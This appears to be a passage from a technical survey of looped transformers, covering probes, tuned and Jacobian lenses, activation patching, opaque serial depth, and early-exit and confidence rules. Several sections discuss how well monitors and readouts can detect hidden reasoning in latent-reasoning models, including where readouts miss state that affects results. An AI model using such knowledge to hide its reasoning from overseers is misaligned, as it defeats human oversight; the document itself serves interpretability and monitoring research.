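| Probe | Trains a small classifier to predict something known, such as the current node, from the hidden state | The state contains information about the node in a form that this classifier can extract |
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate state | The output layer can already decode the answer at that point |
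| Activation patching | Copies all or part of a state from one run into another and lets the model continue | Later steps depend on what the researcher copied |

Reading out an answer after an internal step amounts to applying a logit lens to the state h at the end of that step. Only every-step supervision trains the output layer to read early states, so a poor early readout from a model trained only on its final output may only mean that the output layer doesn't fit those states. A tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix W and a vector b for each depth and applying the unchanged output layer to Wh + b instead of h.

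A trained decoder has the opposite problem, because it can succeed by using patterns that the model doesn't use. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, probed a small looped transformer on questions that it did not yet answer correctly. When the questions were in English-like sentences, a linear probe picked the right answer from 40 options 5.6% of the time. Chance was 2.5%, and the same probe also scored 2.5% on an untrained copy of the model. But a baseline that used only the frequency of each answer scored 4.8%, so uneven data could explain most of the apparent signal. When the questions were in symbols, the probe scored 10.2%, while the untrained copy and the frequency baseline both scored 4.6%. The hidden state contained weak information about answers that the model couldn't yet give. Lam-Muir points out that a classifier can combine scattered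 information that the model's own computation never combines.

Only patching, which copies internal state from one run into another, tests whether the model uses the information in that state. The copied state can disrupt the run because it doesn't fit there, so a changed answer is weak evidence of use unless the new answer is the one the copied state implies. An unchanged answer doesn't rule out use, because the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere or may recompute it.

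### When stored facts become readable

The stored-facts study shows how strongly the training loss affects what an observer can decode. Its authors trained looped transformers to memorise invented biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 people, then measured how well a readout could predict each person's birth city, university, employer, degree subject and date of birth. They expressed the result in bits:

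readable bits = log₂ K − cross-entropy,

where K is the number of possible values and the cross-entropy uses base-2 logarithms. A city drawn from 200 has log₂ 200 = 7.64 bits. A uniform guess scores zero, and a readout that is confidently wrong scores below zero. Averaged over the five facts, the maximum is about 9.3 bits.

With final-only supervision, models that had memorised more people needed more steps. In models with eight steps, a tuned lens reached 95% of its final score after 3.9 steps for 20,000 people and 6.7 steps for 100,000, although the final scores were nearly identical. The lens worked on people whose biographies the model had memorised but which were not used to train the lens. On people missing from the model's training data, it did worse than a uniform guess. The lens was therefore decoding facts stored in the model, not answers it had learned itself.

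For eight combinations of model size, step count and number of people, the researchers also trained a matching model with a loss at every step. The table gives the range across the eight pairs.

| | Final-only supervision | Loss at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own readout after step 1 | −94.1 to −1.2 bits | 8.89 to 8.90 bits |
| Tuned lens after step 1 | −0.6 to 5.3 bits | 8.92 to 8.93 bits |
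| Steps to reach 95% of the final lens score | 2.0 to 6.8 | 1 |

The models in each pair ended within 0.011 bits of each other, so anyone who looked only at final answers would have missed the difference. But the models differed in more than the loss. Those with a loss at every step also had a separate normalisation layer for each step's readout, whereas the final-only models had one readout for all steps.

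*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* fits a new tuned lens at every step of both kinds of model, so a poorly fitting output layer can't alone explain why the final-only states look worse. The states must differ in how easily such a lens can decode them. It is unknown whether the extra losses alone would have produced this difference or whether training also needed the separate normalisation layers. Each version of each pair had only one training run.

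### Replacing an entity in the middle of a chain

Recalling one fact involves no intermediate answer for the model to use later, so the same researchers then studied chains of stored facts. They gave a starting entity and ten relations to a released model that runs its block six times. Training had scored only the final entity, but linear probes could decode the intermediate entities, which appeared in the order of the chain.

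The researchers then tested whether the model depended on them:

1. They ran the model on a base chain and found the last entity up to which the probes had decoded every entity correctly and with high confidence.
2. They ran it on a donor chain with a different starting entity but the same remaining relations.
3. At the position of that last entity, they replaced only the part of the base state that the probes used to tell entities apart.
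4. They let the model continue and checked whether it ended at the donor's answer.

The new state is h + P(h_donor − h), where P keeps only the directions that distinguish entities. Everything else in the base run stays the same.

Replacements at steps 2 to 5 produced the donor's final answer in 79% to 97% of cases, 68 to 82 percentage points more often than replacing an equally large random part of the state. The result at step 1 is less specific, because random replacements there already produced the donor's answer 51% of the time. After replacements at steps 2 to 4, the next two entities on the donor's chain appeared within one further step in 81% to 98% of cases, so one pass through the block can advance the chain by more than one hop.

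Another control used donors that had reached the same entity through different relations. Replacing the entity part of the state with the donor's left the answer unchanged in at least 99.5% of cases, so the model continued from the entity regardless of the relations that had led to it.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate entities decoded from it, although its training never scored them. The evidence covers only one trained model, because the three repetitions used different test chains but the same weights. Models don't always use decodable content this way. Most of the models that Sesodia and colleagues patched did not continue from the decoded node along new arrows, and one of Liang and colleagues' models could barely use old entities that its output layer still identified.

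A successful replacement shows that the next entity depends on the current one, but not how the block finds that next entity. Wu and colleagues went further in their graph models by patching attention patterns, which changed where the block read its next arrow.

### Ouro and Huginn

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, compared Ouro and Huginn, two larger models trained on ordinary text. Ouro was trained with a loss at every step, while Huginn was trained with a loss only at the last step, after a randomly drawn number of steps. The comparison used the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro and ran the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn for 16 steps.

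Their tool estimates how a small change to the state at one layer affects the state at a later target layer. They average this effect over 1,000 pieces of text:

J = average of ∂h_target/∂h.

The Jacobian lens multiplies an intermediate state by J, which uses the model's average response to translate the state into the format of a final one, and then applies the output layer to get words. The logit lens assumes that intermediate states already have that format. The Jacobian lens also provides a direction in the hidden state for each word, which researchers can strengthen, remove or swap for another word's direction.

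Ouro's states are readable at the end of each step because the training loss was applied there. When the output layer was applied directly to these states, its most probable word matched the one the model went on to produce at 64% to 71% of positions, compared with only 1% to 7% for states within a step. For Huginn, the figure was 15% to 25% throughout the loop, with no such peaks. Wang and Reid think that training with random depths has a similar but weaker effect to a loss at every step, because the output layer has to work on states from many depths during training.

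For the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the Jacobian lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" inside Ouro's first step and "Italy" inside its second. Italy isn't in the prompt, so the model had inferred it. When the model added 47 and 38, the readout at the end of step 2 already gave "eighty", although the answer did not settle inside the step until step 4. These sequences look like reasoning, and the interventions were meant to test whether they are.

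In one test, the researchers swapped one intermediate concept for another. For example, swapping one country for another should change the answer to a question about the country's currency. They counted how often Ouro's answer changed to match the swap in 192 trials.

| Steps in which the concept was exchanged | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| 2 only | 21% |
| 3 only | 29% |
| 4 only | 25% |
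| 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |

In the trials where an exchange in step 2 failed, the readout after that step had still changed, and the new answer typically ranked seventh. Later steps reversed the change. By step 4 the new answer had fallen to 44th, and the original answer was back in first place. Wang and Reid conclude that Ouro derives the concept again in each step. An exchange in step 4 failed instead because the original answer was by then too firmly established for one step to displace.

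Erasing a single concept was too narrow a test to show how much the model depended on step 2. When the researchers removed one concept's direction during that step, the model kept all 42 of its correct answers, which could wrongly suggest that the concept played no part. When they instead removed the ten directions that best described the state at each point, the model kept only 6. Removing ten random directions did little harm. Later steps could rebuild one missing concept but not the wider content of the state.

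Huginn's readout was misleading in a different way, because it stayed the same while the model kept recomputing its answer from the prompt. For a prompt about the capital of the country famous for sushi, the lens showed "Tokyo" from the second or third step onwards, as if the model had stored the answer early and kept it. But Huginn receives the encoded prompt again at every step, and the researchers replaced that input with another prompt's partway through the run. The final answer switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, including those where the replacement began at step 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two steps.

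The Jacobian lens measures influence on the target state, so it gives almost no reading for content that the model holds but isn't currently using to choose the next word. A concept missing from the reading may be absent from the state, or present but unused. A concept can also be readable when the model answers incorrectly. The lens could detect the language of a passage in Huginn's state when a question about the passage's author made the language relevant, but Huginn answered none of the eight author questions correctly.

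Every-step supervision may explain why Ouro is so readable at the end of each step, but this comparison can't establish that because the models also differ in size, training data and design. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which follows eight such models through their direct outputs, classes Ouro as a carry loop, in which the prompt enters once and only the looped state passes it on. It puts Huginn among the models that receive the prompt again at every step. This difference alone could affect whether an intervention's effect lasts.

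### The reading depends on where one looks

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for readable reasoning in Huginn with simpler tools. They tracked the ranks of the final answer and the intermediate results in the output as the model ran, and found only limited evidence of an interpretable chain of steps. What they could read depended heavily on which layer of the repeated block they decoded and how. One decoder applied the output layer directly, while the other also used the layers that Huginn runs after its loop, and their results differed systematically.

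Such disagreements may arise because the layers inside a block do different jobs. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many of the models they studied, each layer settles at its own fixed point. In a block with four layers, the state may pass through the same four different points in every step. A readout at the end of each step would then be constant, but one halfway through the block could give a different constant result.

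Blayney and colleagues also report that, in every internal step, the repeated block tends to go through stages similar to those of an ordinary model. In a model that does this, an internal step isn't necessarily a step of reasoning. Each readout may come at the end of a complete attempt at the answer, so a list of readouts would show the results of successive attempts but not the computation within each one.

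### What the readout can't detect

Every-step supervision trains the part of the state that the readout uses, but the state can contain more. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) point out that a loss applied at every step can still miss the hidden state's magnitude. Many language models normalise the state before the output layer. RMSNorm, a common method, divides each number in the state by the root mean square of all of them, which removes the state's magnitude but keeps its direction.

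A state might consist of two numbers, one for each of two classes. The states (2, 1) and (20, 10) both normalise to about (1.26, 0.63). Used as class scores, these values give the first class a probability of 0.65, so the loss at this step is the same for both states. The next step might then add (0, 2) to each state.

| State before | Probability of class 1 | State after adding (0, 2) | Probability of class 1 |
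|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.65 | (2, 3) | 0.40 |
| (20, 10) | 0.65 | (20, 12) | 0.62 |

The update reverses the first state's preference but hardly affects the second's. If the block kept adding (0, 2), the second state would need six steps to change its answer. A loss on the readout may therefore not reflect how hard a state is to revise.

It is realistic to give both states the same update. In the models that Sharma and Vu study, the block also normalises its input, but adds its result to the original state:

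F(h) = h + B(Norm(h)).

The two states have the same normalised form, so B returns the same vector for both. The change in a state's direction is roughly inversely proportional to the state's size, so a state ten times as large turns about a tenth as far.

Later losses do provide some information about size, because the two states have different readouts after the update. But the larger the state, the less a change in its size affects those readouts, so this signal is weakest when it would be most useful. The direct signal is also small. In the trained models, the share of the readout gradient that pointed along the state's size was about 10⁻⁸ with normalised readouts and between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ without normalisation.

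Sharma and Vu trained four-step looped language models three times for each setting. The table gives averages for their 44-million-parameter model. The penalty in the last row is an extra loss term that grows with the squared size of the state.

| Steps with a loss | Readout | Size of the final state | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last only | Normalised | 5,674 | 5.40 |
| Last only | Not normalised | 15 | 5.30 |
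| All four | Normalised | 39,207 | 6.04 |
| All four | Not normalised | 44 | 5.38 |
| All four | Normalised, with a penalty on size | 17 | 5.44 |

With normalised readouts, adding losses at the earlier steps didn't control the state's size. The state was on average about seven times as large as with a loss on the last step alone. The penalty kept it small without changing the readout, so normalising did not make the growth unavoidable.

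The models with very large states hardly used their later steps. On a separate test sample, their perplexity was 5.58 after one step and 5.59 after four. With the penalty, perplexity improved from 5.22 after one step to 5.00 after four. Without it, the later updates were too small to make a difference, so the four readouts were nearly identical. An observer might wrongly conclude from those readouts that the model had checked its answer three times.

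These experiments measured perplexity, not the correction of wrong answers, so the claim that large states are harder to revise is inferred from the formula and the lack of change between steps. Sharma and Vu deliberately removed the normalisation between steps that some looped models, including Ouro, have. That normalisation would turn (2, 1) and (20, 10) into the same state before the next step began. Size is only one example, because any part of the state that the readout ignores but the next step uses could cause the same kind of problem.

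### What each kind of target puts on display

Training every step on the same target makes the readouts easy to interpret. Each one is the model's current best answer to the same question, so a change from one step to the next is a change in that answer. In Ouro, for example, each readout is a prediction of the next word.

The drawback is that the loss penalises a readout for showing anything other than C, so a model that needs D, B and E on the way to C can lower its loss by keeping them in directions that the output layer ignores. The readouts then predict C better but are weaker evidence of how the model reaches it. A probe may still find the intermediate nodes, as it did in the two ordinary transformers that Sesodia and colleagues successfully trained with early losses on the final answer.

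Step-specific targets make the intermediate nodes visible and name them, so an observer can compare each one with the correct procedure and see where a run first goes wrong. A series of guesses at C would not reveal this. But the loss trains the readout to show the nodes without requiring the model to use them, so the model described at the start of this section, which finds C at once and displays the nodes separately, would have a perfect score.

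Fan and colleagues' model has extra positions, one for each token of a written solution. After training, applying the output layer to these positions recovers most of the correct solution steps. It also gives some probability to other valid steps that were not in the training solutions, so the decoded steps are not purely memorised. But the model computes its answer from the hidden states at those positions, not from the decoded tokens, and these states can contain more information than the most likely token.

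The loss at those positions also scores each token separately. Suppose the problem is to find how long it takes to write three books of 400 pages at 20 pages a day. One solution starts with 3 × 400 = 1200, and another starts with 400 ÷ 20 = 20. If the model represents both solutions at once, taking the most likely token at each position could produce a line that belongs to neither, such as "3 ÷ 400 = 20". Each token would come from a valid solution, but the line would not describe anything the model had calculated. Fan and colleagues rely on a second loss, on the answer, to favour hidden states that are consistent with each other.

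Some indirect evidence suggests that models trained on step-specific targets use the intermediate answers they display. Wu and colleagues' stepwise models continued to the ninth node when given an extra step, which would be surprising if they had only been producing steps towards an answer they had already computed. Shapiro's model kept giving the intermediate names after the labels were removed, although the final-only loss had put little pressure on it to change. A direct test would be to replace the displayed node partway through a run and check whether the rest of the walk follows the replacement, as the stored-facts researchers did with chains.

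### When a readout counts as an interpretable point

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much hidden reasoning a model can do. They treat the model's computation as a network of simple operations and mark certain points as interpretable, such as the words of a written chain of thought. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations between interpretable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. That circuit is hard to find, so they calculate upper bounds. For Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary language model, the bound is 11,662 operations for each word it writes.

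Looping multiplies this depth. Suppose one pass through a block is 300 operations deep, the output layer adds 20, and the model runs eight steps. If only the input and the final answer are interpretable, the depth is 8 × 300 + 20 = 2,420. If the hidden state after every step were interpretable too, the longest opaque stretch would be 300 operations.

Adding a readout after every step does not by itself reduce the figure from 2,420 to 300. The next step receives the hidden state, not the readout, so the longest chain of operations bypasses all eight readouts. In written chain of thought, by contrast, the words go back into the model. A readout shortens the opaque stretch only if it is all that the next step receives, or if it translates the hidden state well enough for the state itself to count as interpretable. The states (2, 1) and (20, 10) have the same readout but respond differently to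 the same update, so in that case the readout omits something that affects the result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two tests for an interpretable point, though they don't formally define one. One test is whether people can use the information at that point to answer questions about the model's reasoning. On the walk to C, readouts trained on a repeated target might show when the model reached high confidence in its answer, but not whether it passed through E. Step-specific readouts suggest whether it did, but checking this requires an intervention.

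The other test is whether training encouraged that point to contain something people can understand. Training a model to imitate human text is a reason to expect this, and other incentives weaken that expectation. Ouro's readouts pass fairly well because each one is trained to predict human-written text. The hidden states behind them pass less clearly because the loss at later steps also trains them to be useful for further computation. Cutting the gradient between supervised steps would remove that incentive.

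A low opaque serial depth would still not explain how the model computes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that an interpretable point is a snapshot of part of the computation, not an account of the algorithm. Written reasoning sometimes explains the algorithm because it imitates people explaining themselves. Four correct nodes on a walk don't explain it unless the observer already knows the rule that connects them.

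Detecting a particular behaviour may not require a full explanation of how the model computes. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a model had changed its answer because of a hint in the question. Their models reason in hidden states, but feed each final state back as the next item in a sequence instead of running a block repeatedly on the same input. Across maths and general-knowledge questions, the most consistent monitor was a probe on the model's internal activations as it produced the answer. Monitors that read a text translation of the hidden reasoning came close to the probe on maths after special training, but not on general-knowledge questions. How well monitoring worked depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words.

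## When can an intermediate answer be trusted enough to stop?

A looped model that has the right answer after two steps wastes computation by running longer, and it may lose the answer. Early exit lets the stopping step depend on the input, so easy inputs can stop sooner than hard ones. Zhu and colleagues tested the larger Ouro model, after extra training on reasoning, on a set of olympiad-level science and maths problems. It scored 69% with two steps, 76% with four and 39% with eight.

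Early exit requires good answers at early steps and a signal that identifies them without access to the correct answer, but a model can have one without the other.

### Confidence and calibration

The simplest signal is the model's confidence, the probability the readout gives to its top answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct.

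Suppose three models answer the same 100 questions, 60 easier and 40 harder, and can run for six steps. After step 3, each has the same 74 answers right, 54 on the easier questions and 20 on the harder ones. The models differ only in confidence.

| Model | Confidence on the easier questions (90% right) | Confidence on the harder questions (50% right) | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | Yes |
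| B | 0.74 | 0.74 | Yes |
| C | 0.99 | 0.95 | No |

Model B is calibrated, but no threshold on its confidence can separate the easier questions from the harder ones. Model C is overconfident, yet a confidence threshold of 0.97 separates them as well as any threshold on model A. Calibration alone is therefore a poor measure of an early-exit signal, as *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) notes, citing earlier work. Calibration still matters to a user who wants to know how likely an answer is to be right.

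Now suppose that running to step 6 would raise the score on the harder questions from 20 to 30 and leave the easier answers unchanged. Stopping at step 3 on the easier questions gives the same 84 correct answers as running every question to the end, with an average of 4.2 steps instead of 6. Six of the early answers are wrong, but further steps would not have corrected them. A signal can therefore be reliable for deciding when to stop without being reliable for judging whether the answer is right.

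### How Ouro learns when to exit

Ouro has a trained exit gate, a single linear layer that reads the hidden state. During pretraining, the loss for each predicted token works as follows:

1. After each internal step t, the output layer predicts the next token, and the program computes the cross-entropy ℓₜ.
2. The gate gives λₜ, the chance of exiting at step t if the model hasn't exited already.
3. The program turns these chances into a probability for each exit: pₜ = λₜ(1 − λ₁) … (1 − λₜ₋₁). The last step receives whatever probability remains.
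4. The loss is L = Σₜ pₜℓₜ − βH(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the exit distribution.

If λ is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 at the first three of four steps, the exit probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. At inference, the model adds these up and exits at the first step where the total reaches a chosen threshold. It exits at step 2 if the threshold is 0.5 and at step 3 if it is 0.7.

The entropy term keeps the exit distribution from collapsing onto the last step. If the four losses were fixed and the gate could choose any distribution, the best choice would be

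pₜ proportional to exp(−ℓₜ/β).

The table applies this formula to made-up losses of 2.60, 2.40, 2.35 and 2.33. Zhu and colleagues used a β of 0.1 at first and 0.05 later.

| β | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

The entropy term spreads the probability across steps with similar losses, though a clearly worse step still gets almost none. Without the term, an advantage of 0.02 is enough to move all the probability to the last step.

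In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the gate. The gate's target probability of continuing after step t is σ(50(I − 0.005)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and I is the amount by which step t lowered the loss, or zero if the loss rose. An improvement of 0.05 gives a target of 0.90, and no improvement gives 0.44. The gate is therefore never trained to exit with near certainty at any one step, and whether it stops depends on the exit probability accumulated over the steps.

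On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored about 64% at an average of 2.5 steps with the first version of the gate and 66% after the second stage of training. It scored 67% when it ran all four steps. A much simpler rule, which stops when the hidden state changes by less than a set amount, came within one or two points of the better gate.

### When the exit gate also weights the losses

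In Ouro's first training stage, pₜ is both the probability of exiting at a step and the weight on that step's loss. If the gate gives step 1 a probability of 0.02 on hard problems, step 1's readout gets only 2% of the full direct learning signal on them. Step 1 then stays bad at hard problems, which makes the low probability look justified. So if the model rarely exits early, we can't tell whether early answers are inherently poor or whether the gate prevented them from improving.

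*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* fixes the loss weights before training and chooses a stopping rule only afterward. The main task is whole-number arithmetic modulo 23, on expressions with up to ten operations. The model runs four transformer layers up to six times. The researchers compared equal weights with a geometric series, in which each step before the last takes 30% of the remaining weight and the last takes the rest, giving weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17.

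The stopping rule for the models with fixed weights uses the margin, which is the gap between the two highest answer scores. The other models learned a gate together with the rest of the network, and their loss pulled the exit distribution towards either equal or geometric weights. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reach each accuracy, over three training runs.

| Training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
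|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Same step for every input | 4.50 | 6.00 | Not reached |
| Equal weights | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| Linear gate, equal | Gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate, equal | Gate | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Geometric weights | Same step for every input | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Geometric weights | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
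| Linear gate, geometric | Gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Two-layer gate, geometric | Gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |

The models with geometric weights reached 99% accuracy even when they stopped at the same step on every input. The gated models paired with the same geometric series never reached 98%, even though they could stop at a different step for each input and used the best entropy setting found for each model. The gated models' lower accuracy therefore comes partly from what they learned, not only from when they stopped.

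A timing test illustrates this with one model of each kind. The gated model scored 75.4% when it exited after an average of 1.59 steps, only slightly below the 76.1% it scored when it ran all six. The model with geometric weights scored 100% both with all six steps and when a confidence rule stopped it after an average of 1.26. Stopping early cut this second model's time per example by only about a quarter, because the loop takes up a small part of the total running time in such a small model.

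To check whether the gates were too weak, the researchers froze trained models and fitted new gates to them. On a model trained with fixed weights, the new gates came close to full accuracy with far fewer steps. On a model trained jointly with a gate, the new gates did no better than the original. The researchers conclude that training a gate jointly with the model can harm the answers the gate chooses from, not that learned gates must fail. *LoopICL* (2026), a looped model for tables of data, avoids this problem by freezing the model and training only a gate with fewer than 20,000 parameters.

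Weighting early steps heavily can also do harm. When the first step had 70% of the weight instead of 30%, later steps got worse and the highest achievable accuracy fell.

The differences were smaller on parity, where the model decides whether a string of up to 40 bits contains an odd or even number of 1s.

| Training | Accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, confidence rule | 99.6% | 1.30 |
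| Linear gate, equal | 99.6% | 1.77 |
| Two-layer gate, equal | 99.6% | 2.37 |
| Geometric weights, confidence rule | 99.0% | 1.24 |
| Linear gate, geometric | 98.8% | 1.42 |
| Two-layer gate, geometric | 98.7% | 2.28 |

On this task the gates matched the accuracy of the fixed weights and cost only some extra steps.

Confidence rules probably work on the models with fixed weights partly because those models were trained on the output of every step. With final-only supervision, the output layer is never trained to decode the early states, so its probabilities at those steps may be meaningless. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, a separately fitted decoder predicted the facts better than the output layer did at the intermediate steps of the final-only models.

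### Choosing a stopping rule for Ouro

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* also compares Ouro's gate with simple stopping rules, based on either confidence or the amount of change between steps, on six benchmarks and two model sizes. In five of the twelve comparisons the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate, in seven it used fewer steps, and in three it did both. On HellaSwag, the smaller Ouro scored 72.8% at 3.94 steps with the gate and 72.9% at 3.13 steps with a rule based on hidden-state movement. For the larger model, the gate used fewer steps with nearly the same accuracy, scoring 77.5% at 2.93 steps, compared with 77.6% at 3.69 for the best simple rule. These tests can't show how Ouro would have done with fixed loss weights, because nobody retrained it.

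Which stopping method saves more computation can also depend on how the threshold is chosen. Pagadala compared the smaller Ouro's gate with a probe trained to predict whether the current answer will stay the same at all later steps. Both were allowed to lose at most one percentage point of accuracy compared with running all four steps. When only the estimated loss on the development questions had to be below one point, the gate saved more computation, by 2.2% of the four-step total. When the upper end of the estimate's uncertainty range also had to be below one point, the probe saved more, by 5.3%. Pagadala registered the main comparison in advance and ran it once on 8,517 unseen questions.

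The probe did not clearly outperform an untrained rule that measures how much the answer probabilities change between steps. A threshold that is safe on familiar questions may also fail on new ones. On Social IQa, a benchmark Pagadala had not used to develop the probe, the probe stopped too early and lost 3.26 points, while the gate stayed within the limit.

### Certainty in the Continuous Thought Machine

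The Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) has no separate gate, but certainty determines one of the two steps used in its training loss. Darlow and colleagues suggest that a user could stop the model once certainty passes a threshold. On ImageNet, every picture reached a certainty of 0.5 in fewer than 20 of the 50 steps. Only about 80% reached 0.8, most of them in fewer than 10 steps.

These thresholds are less demanding than they look. With 1,000 classes, a readout that splits its probability evenly over 32 of them has a certainty of 0.5. An even split over four classes, each with a probability of 0.25, gives 0.8. For these thresholds, Darlow and colleagues report top-5 accuracy, which counts a picture as correct if the right class is among the five most probable.

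They also compared the current readout with the most certain readout so far. Up to about step 15, the current readout was a sensible choice because later answers were generally better. After that, the most certain readout was more accurate than the current one.

The paper describes the CTM as very well calibrated, but its calibration plot uses the chosen class's probability averaged over all the steps so far, not the probability at a single step. If that probability is 0.20, 0.50, 0.90 and 0.96 over four steps, the average is 0.64. If such answers are right 64% of the time, the plot shows perfect calibration even though the last probability, 0.96, is far too high. Low early probabilities can therefore offset later overconfidence, so the plot doesn't establish that a user can rely on the probability at the exit step.

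Hannagan's freezing experiment on the released model is another reason for caution, because confidence rose even as accuracy collapsed.

### Practising with earlier answers

A model could also learn to give its later answers sooner. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Practice Makes Fluent*, trained Ouro to do this in Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements. They kept a frozen copy of the model from before practice and used its step-4 predictions as targets, so practice needed no new labels or rewards. Their method has three parts:

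- A first loss trains the step-1 prediction to match the frozen copy's step-4 prediction.
- A second loss, the anchor, keeps the current step-4 prediction close to the same target.
- The exit gate learns to balance agreement with the current step-4 prediction against the cost of more steps. Its gradients don't change the rest of the model.

The anchor is needed because all the steps share weights, so training the first step also changes the last. The table shows the smaller Ouro's average number of achievements in new game worlds.

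| Answer taken at | Before practice | Practice without the anchor | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.00 | 4.86 | 4.62 |
| Step 2 | 1.02 | 6.74 | 5.08 |
| Step 3 | 6.10 | 7.86 | 7.71 |
| Step 4 | 7.12 | 6.31 | 8.07 |
| The gate's choice | 7.21 | 7.05 | 8.24 |

Without the anchor, the first three steps improved but the fourth got worse. The gate then scored 7.05, while always stopping at step 3 would have scored 7.86. The gate was trained to match the step-4 prediction, which practice had damaged, and this helps explain the lower score. Standard deviations were about 0.5 to 0.9 over seven repetitions, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

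With the full method, the average exit in Crafter fell from 3.63 steps to 2.66. On a set of language benchmarks, practice lowered the average exit from 3.05 steps to 2.48 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.4% compared with 65.3%. Seo and colleagues also applied the method to a robot arm with a different looped model. The arm's success rate rose from 62.3% to 74.6%, and the average number of steps for each group of actions fell from 8.25 to 3.46.

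An earlier exit doesn't always save computation. When Ouro writes text, each new token uses the stored states of earlier tokens at every internal step, so those states must be computed even if an earlier token took its answer at step 2. As Pagadala points out, Ouro's released code runs all four steps for every token and then selects a readout. Seo and colleagues also tested a scheme in which each token stops computing at its exit. This risked freezing states too early, which ruined the result in the Mealy-machine models, but the practised model still earned 8.02 achievements in new worlds, compared with 7.19 before practice with all the steps computed.

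### Stable, confident and wrong

Every signal in this section comes from the model itself. A confidence rule uses a single readout and a convergence rule compares one step with the next, but neither checks the answer against the problem. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) therefore counts a run as successful only if it reaches a correct fixed point. Convergence alone is easy to achieve, since a model that moves towards the same state for every input would pass any convergence test.

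Checking whether an answer survives small disturbances may not help a user detect a wrong one. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) measured how sensitive the answers of three ordinary language models were to small changes in the hidden state, and found that confident wrong answers were not systematically more fragile than confident correct ones. These models had no loops, so the result may not carry over to recurrent models, but the Hierarchical Reasoning Model sometimes settles on a wrong Sudoku grid in much the same way.

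A stricter threshold doesn't help if the wrong answer also passes it. Pagadala's probe is trained to predict whether the answer will change, so if a model has settled on a wrong Sudoku grid, "stop" would be the probe's correct output. A short program can reject that grid by finding the repeated digits, but most questions put to a language model have no such check.
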